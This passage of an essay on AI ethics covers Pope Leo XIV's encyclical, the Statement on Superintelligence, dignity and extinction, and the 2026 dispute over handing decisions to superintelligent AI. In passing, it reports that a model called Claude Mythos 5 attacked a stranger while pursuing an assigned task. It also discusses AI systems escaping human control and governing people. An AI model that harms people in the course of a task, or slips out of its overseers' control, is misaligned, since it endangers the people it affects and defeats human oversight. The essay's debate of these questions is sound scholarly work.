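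The line between healing and surpassing is also hard to draw. The Vatican gratefully acknowledges that technology has remedied many evils that used to "harm and limit human beings". Removing an old man's cataract is plainly healing. An implant that doubled a student's memory looks more like surpassing, but the same implant might only restore the memory of a patient with dementia.

Leo's argument works better for judging attitudes than for sorting technologies. The surgeon operates because the old man already matters, whether or not he can see. Someone who regards unimproved people as obsolete wants the implant for a different reason, and might not much mind if machines replaced humanity. Some philosophers reject this contrast and defend the dignity of posthuman beings. Leo's argument here does not depend on paragraph 99, because even a machine with a rich inner life would not give anyone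 a reason to treat humans as obsolete.

### The missing superintelligence

The encyclical disappointed people who fear that machines will soon become much cleverer than humans. They argued that declaring AI to be only a tool, with no mind, let Leo pass over superintelligence and human extinction. They had hoped that a document on safeguarding humanity would address what happens when people are no longer the most capable beings on Earth.

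*Magnifica Humanitas* has headings on unemployment, digital dependency, new forms of slavery, truth and democracy, war and transhumanism, but none on superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. When Leo XIV warns about power, he mostly means companies, governments and armies that have too much of it.

The critics are less convincing when they blame the denial of mind. *Antiqua et Nova* was just as firm that AI cannot think, yet it discussed both subjects. It mentioned the hope of building AI that could perform any task that human intelligence can, the claim that such AI might become superintelligent, and the fear that it could "eclipse the human person". It also warned that people may become less able to control models as the models get better at learning independently. According to Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI*, the note also repeats Francis's call to ban weapons that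 strike without direct human intervention, because they pose an "existential risk".

The Vatican reasoned that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans give them, but sometimes in ways nobody can reconstruct. Wiener's bottle factory pursued the goal its owner gave it, and Claude Mythos 5 was probably trying to finish a task people had set it when it attacked a stranger. So a tool in the Vatican's sense can be out of control, and its makers can still be responsible for it.

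Another possible explanation for the omission is theological. Catholics believe that history will end with the return of Christ, so some readers suggested that a pope cannot take seriously the idea of machines ending it first. But Leo does mention nuclear war, and believing that humanity will survive until the end of time does not rule out billions of people dying before then.

The best defence of Leo is that the duties he wrote about apply at every level of machine ability, and that popes have no special skill in forecasting technology. Several of his proposals would also reduce the danger his critics have in mind. If governments agreed to restrain the race to build more powerful AI, companies would have more time to test their models. People who refuse to regard humanity as a stage to be surpassed have a firm reason to object to its replacement by anything, however impressive.

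But those proposals leave a gap. Accountability usually comes after the harm, which would be too late if the harm were human extinction. Communities cannot question a company about a model it uses only on its own premises, as they can question a hospital about software it wants to introduce. And when Leo asks in paragraph 107 who will choose the values of AI, he assumes that the machines will follow the chosen values, which engineers do not yet know how to guarantee. Leo could have added the Vatican's earlier warning about diminishing control without changing paragraph 99.

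## The Statement on Superintelligence: what dignity adds to the case against extinction and loss of control

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, seven months before Leo XIV published an encyclical that did not discuss superintelligence. The statement, signed by thousands of people, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". A paragraph above this demand lists the fears behind it, which range from economic obsolescence and disempowerment through "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" to human extinction.

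Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the statement's first supporters. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and several religious leaders also signed, and no previous open letter about AI safety had attracted a broader group. The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The variety of signatories is evidence that the worry is widespread, but it doesn't show how likely the disaster is.

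The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition concerns capability, so it requires thinking only in the functional sense. Someone who agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing could sign the statement without contradicting himself.

### What the word adds

An earlier statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, warned of extinction but did not mention dignity. A hypothetical country in which AI does nearly all the work shows what the word might add. Everyone is alive, people vote and speak freely, and the elected government firmly controls the machines. Parliament then decides that hospitals should treat patients in order of their economic usefulness, so a retired bus driver waits behind an engineer. The country has not suffered the extinction, loss of freedom or loss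 of control over AI that the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence fear, but its government has stopped treating the bus driver as the engineer's equal. If AI made most people economically useless, they would be in his position.

Dignity also helps to explain why some losses are wrongs. Islanders lose their freedom to travel whether a storm or a government cuts off their island. But the government also insults them if it does so because they are easier to manage there, even if it sends plenty of food.

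Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, makes a complaint of this kind in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he says. The complaint would be fair even if the systems turned out to be harmless. It also explains the second condition. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and would cure diseases that kill millions, but two-thirds of the public still opposed it, the prohibition would stay in force, which is hard to justify by counting lives.

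Public support is much less than everyone's consent. If 70 per cent of the world's 8 billion people accepted a 1 per cent chance that a machine would kill everybody, the other 2.4 billion would face the same chance without agreeing to it. A strict constraint might give each of them a veto. But nearly every large project puts some stranger at some risk, so such a rule would also stop people from building hospitals and railways. Requiring "strong public buy-in" is a compromise that gives people a say but still allows a project to go ahead when some of them object.

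### Is dignity a useless concept?

In a 2003 article in the British Medical Journal, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that dignity is a useless concept because it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed in his 2008 article "The Stupidity of Dignity" and pointed out that people readily trade dignity for other things, as when they have a colonoscopy for the sake of their health.

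Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, make the same criticisms of appeals to dignity in AI ethics. They note that the EU's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it, and that people have invoked dignity both for and against robots that care for the elderly. They say the word provokes strong feelings and can become a "conversation stopper". They also think it often stands in for something more specific, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm.

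Their paper also helps to answer Pinker. It separates *status dignity*, which depends on rank, manners or merit, from *intrinsic dignity*, which every human being has. Pinker's colonoscopy patient loses some composure, and so some status dignity, but he keeps his equal worth. Rueda and colleagues also point out that if nothing can remove intrinsic dignity, it is unclear how AI could threaten it. They give the natural answer, that people who speak of a violation of dignity probably mean that someone was treated as if he had none.

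The charge that dignity stands in for other values is harder to answer. Deleting the word from the statement wouldn't change the demand. "Equality" would cover the case of the bus driver, and "consent" would cover Aguirre's complaint. But a person can value equality and consent and still trade them for enough extra health or wealth, while someone who treats dignity as a constraint rules out certain trades. It's unclear from the statement whether its signatories mean anything so strong, and many of them probably don't.

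In *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University defends the use of the word "dignity." He argues that complicated words should be defined, and compares banning them to performing surgery with a machete. He dismisses the worry that dignity is a Western idea by pointing out that "ethics" comes from ancient Greece. His main argument is that dignity serves a political purpose in human rights law by giving people who disagree about philosophy a shared reason to prevent atrocities. He thinks anyone who wants to remove that foundation should first have a better one ready.

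Green overstates his opponents' position, since Rueda and colleagues object mainly to vague uses of the word "dignity". Green also admits that nobody knows how many atrocities it has prevented. But his political argument suits the statement, because a bishop and an atheist can both sign it. They would have to be more specific about dignity if they drafted a law together.

### What would be wrong with extinction?

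People who agree that it would be terrible for a machine to kill everyone disagree about why, so the philosopher Émile Torres asks what would be wrong with it. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates *Going Extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *Being Extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. Similarly, a woman may dread dying but have no fear of being dead.

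On *equivalence views*, human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. It is terrible if it involves suffering and early death, but not bad at all if it happens because everyone freely decides not to have children. Torres holds a qualified view of this kind and adds that the last people alive might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because nobody could comfort them with the thought that life would go on.

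On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because survivors could rebuild. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that extinction would prevent 500 trillion future lives, assuming humanity would otherwise last another 10 million years, with about 5 billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years.

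According to *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without people would be better than one with them, either because it would contain no human misery or because people would no longer damage the rest of nature. Most people who hold these views reject killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks humanity should die out, but only by having no more children.

Torres does not discuss dignity as a separate view. Someone who treats dignity as a constraint would disagree with both equivalence theorists and further-loss theorists about some of the possible endings.

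| How a superintelligence ends humanity | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Dignity as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| It kills everyone violently | Extremely bad | Extremely bad, and the lost future makes it worse | A grave wrong to everyone who dies |
| It kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad only if death harms the person who dies | Extremely bad | A grave wrong to everyone who dies |
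| It tricks everyone into having no children | Bad to the extent that people suffer | Extremely bad | A wrong to everyone it deceives |
| It persuades everyone by honest argument to have no children | Not bad | Extremely bad | Not a wrong to anyone |

If a machine cannot wrong anybody, the people who built and released it are to blame for the wrongs in the last column. They may be to blame even if the disaster never happens. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. A company that knowingly exposed everyone alive to a risk of that size, without asking them, would be gambling with other people's lives for its own purposes.

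Dignity therefore gives a strong reason to oppose killing people or gambling with their lives. It also rules out some actions that further-loss views seem to recommend. If 500 trillion future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in ten thousand is worth 50 billion lives on average. Someone whose only aim was to maximise the expected number of lives could justify killing a billion people to lower the risk by that much. Many further-loss theorists would refuse, but they need some principle besides the arithmetic to explain why.

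It is much harder to use dignity to object to the absence of humanity, because people who never exist have no dignity to violate. The German philosopher Hans Jonas offered one way, arguing that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do, and that people therefore have a duty not to destroy the future possibility of such life. This gives a reason to regret even a voluntary extinction. But a duty to keep the species going would require somebody to bear children, and forcing a woman to do so for that purpose would treat her as a means. A defender of dignity can therefore accept Jonas's duty only as a ban on destroying humanity's future.

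### Replacement by machines

People who agree that humanity must not go extinct may still disagree about who counts as human. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". A superintelligence that killed every human being would fit this definition, so humanity in Bostrom's sense would not be extinct.

Some people in the AI industry would not greatly mind if machines replaced humans. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. Sutton imagined machines taking over and killing everyone, and asked, "is it so bad?" They also repeat a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

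Yudkowsky and Soares accept that machines could matter morally, and would like humanity to create new kinds of minds one day. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious and probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares tells a story about a machine that burns every child on Earth for fuel and uses the energy to build galaxies full of very complex puppet shows, with nobody there to watch them.

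Their argument makes consciousness matter in a way it doesn't for most dangers of AI, because it is hard to see how a system that experiences nothing could be a worthy successor. But the argument depends on a prediction, and someone might reply that the machines will be conscious and very happy.

Dignity counts against human extinction even if the AIs that replaced us had dignity too. In his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom opposed writers who feared that technology would destroy human dignity by changing human nature. He argued that beings who had gone beyond the human condition could also have dignity, because a being's moral status depends on what it is and what it could become, not on its ancestry. He compared this to the way societies had come to recognise the full moral status of women and of people of other races. He seems to be right about moral status, though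 the Pope objects that hoping to surpass humanity encourages contempt for the frail. But recognising the worth of new beings gives nobody permission to kill the existing ones.

The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli raises a further difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asking whom "us" covers when people warn that AI may kill us all. On one theory, *animalism*, each of us is a living organism, so an electronic machine could never be one of us. On the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind, held together by such things as memories, plans and character. If such minds could run on computer chips, some superintelligent machines might belong to our group, and their survival could count as ours.

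Suppose the environment becomes so poisonous that people can survive only by replacing everything except their brains with machinery. They remember their childhoods and stay married to the same people. Sauchelli argues that an animalist would have to say that humanity had gone extinct, which few people would believe. He doesn't choose between the theories, but he doubts that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that defines us.

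Sauchelli's question matters a great deal for deciding whether humanity has gone extinct, but very little for judging the killing. If superintelligent machines were some of us and murdered the rest, humanity's survival through them would not excuse the murders, just as the survival of a family name does not excuse a man who murders his brothers.

If conscious machines peacefully replaced people over several centuries because people freely had fewer children, nobody could complain that a constraint on how to treat people had been violated. Anyone who still objected would need a different reason, such as love of human beings in particular.

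Such love can look unfair toward other minds. Rueda and colleagues observe that belief in human dignity has usually rested on the belief that people are superior to every other species, and that discoveries about animals or AI might undermine it. But believing that every human being has dignity doesn't require believing that nothing else does. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon argues that an AI with the right properties could have dignity in Kant's sense.

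In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, the geopolitical scholar Nayef Al-Rodhan wants to link dignity to intelligence and agency, "not biology alone", but he also fears that giving full moral status to machines that cannot be hurt or held to account would undermine human dignity. His proposal is risky if dignity comes in degrees, because a superintelligence would then have far more of it than any person, and a newborn baby would have hardly any. His fear is easier to share, because a machine that could make 10 billion copies of itself in a week could outvote humanity at the next election if each copy had a vote. People could respect the machine's interests without giving it that power.

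### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much power people should give to superintelligent machines. People had already been discussing the subject for weeks. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a vision, common among AI developers in San Francisco, in which people would survive in comfort but an AI would decide the direction of their civilisation. She called this "handover". She quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who would be willing to tell such a machine "please arrange the world as you see fit", provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asked how anybody could establish that, and at what point most of humanity would consent.

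Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, called the expectation that machines will take charge a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they all think it is good.

On 25 November the news site Axios connected this view with Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported, partly from unnamed sources, that some employees there had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe to do so. The reasoning resembles the argument that insisting on driving seems irrational, or even unethical, if statistics show that self-driving cars kill fewer people. An Anthropic spokesperson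 replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also quoted two executives at the company's rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

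Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his principle that a society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He called letting AI govern a terrible idea, but had mixed views about letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

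Commentators disagreed about whether Amodei had changed his position. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks he had not, and calls the Axios account uncharitable, since people already let AI make some decisions whenever they ask it to write software. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

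Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit his distinction. He had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, that AI systems might one day lead scientific research, and that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. The remark that fits least well is from a 2024 essay, where he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered this as one possibility and suggested that the system could derive its judgements from human values.

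The distinction is useful, but some decisions fall on both sides of it. Suppose a program matches donated kidneys to patients and saves more lives than a committee of doctors would. It is completing a task, but it also decides who lives. People are still governing if parliament has settled whether younger patients should come first and the program applies that rule, but the program is governing if it chooses the rule, even though the patient gets the same letter either way. Banning a formal handover would not be enough, because people could also lose their influence unintentionally as they delegate one task after another, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

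The chief executives' public positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and all their companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Mowshowitz thinks that none of them has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative to handover is worse, except not building it. Not building it is close to what the Statement on Superintelligence demands. The statement calls for consensus that superintelligence will be controllable as well as safe, so it would also rule out a perfectly benevolent machine that nobody could overrule.

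### Three per cent or one per cent

Suppose, using invented figures, that human government carries a 3 per cent risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, perhaps through nuclear war, and that rule by a superintelligent AI carries a 1 per cent risk. With 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 240 million under human rule and 80 million under AI rule, so someone who counts only deaths would choose the AI.

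A person who counts only outcomes could still choose human rule, because governing themselves may be one of the things that make people's lives go well. Say that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that the catastrophe would come at the start. AI rule then gives each person an extra 0.8 years on average (2 per cent of 40). If living under a government of their own is worth *s* extra years of life to each survivor, human rule is better when

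0.97 × (40 + *s*) > 0.99 × 40,

which means when *s* is more than about ten months. Plenty of people might give up ten months of life for that. Counting future generations adds weight to both sides, because they would be more likely to exist under AI rule but would also live their whole lives under the machine.

The choice also depends on how far people trust the 1 per cent estimate. If there is a one-in-four chance that engineers have misjudged the AI, and the risk in that case is 10 per cent, the overall risk under AI rule is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 per cent, slightly higher than under human rule. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger, which its developer did not foresee, suggests that a one-in-four chance of misjudgement is not too pessimistic. Voters might also be unable to replace a bad superintelligence the way they can replace a bad government.

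Someone who treats dignity as a constraint would reject AI rule without doing these calculations, unless the people it would govern had agreed to it. On this view, adults have a right to run their common affairs, even badly, and a machine that took over for their own good would be treating them like children. Germany's constitutional court used similarly absolute reasoning when it forbade the state to shoot down hijacked airliners. But shooting down an airliner kills the passengers, whereas AI rule would make everyone less likely to die, so the case for the constraint is weaker here.

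The constraint becomes very hard to defend if the risk under human rule is 30 per cent. Human rule would then cause 2.4 billion deaths on average, and the constraint would still forbid the change. Amodei's "never", which covers security as well as efficiency, would also forbid it if taken literally. A father who was told that keeping his vote meant a 30 per cent chance of his daughter dying might reasonably give up the vote. Defenders can reply that the constraint gives way when enough lives are at stake, but then they have to say how many, which again requires calculation.

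The constraint is also a poor argument for human rule in a dictatorship. A woman whose government has never allowed an election would lose no vote if a machine replaced it. She could object that nobody had asked her, but she could make the same complaint about the dictator.

Consent offers the best way to reconcile AI rule with human dignity. If people voted for AI rule after an honest debate, and could vote to end it, a defender of dignity would have much less to object to, and forbidding the experiment might itself treat the voters like children. But the machine may be safer than human government only because it can overrule people. If voters can dismiss it at any time, they can do so just before a war it would have prevented, and the risk rises back towards 3 per cent. Removing that power would let one generation's vote bind all later ones, who never had a chance to agree.
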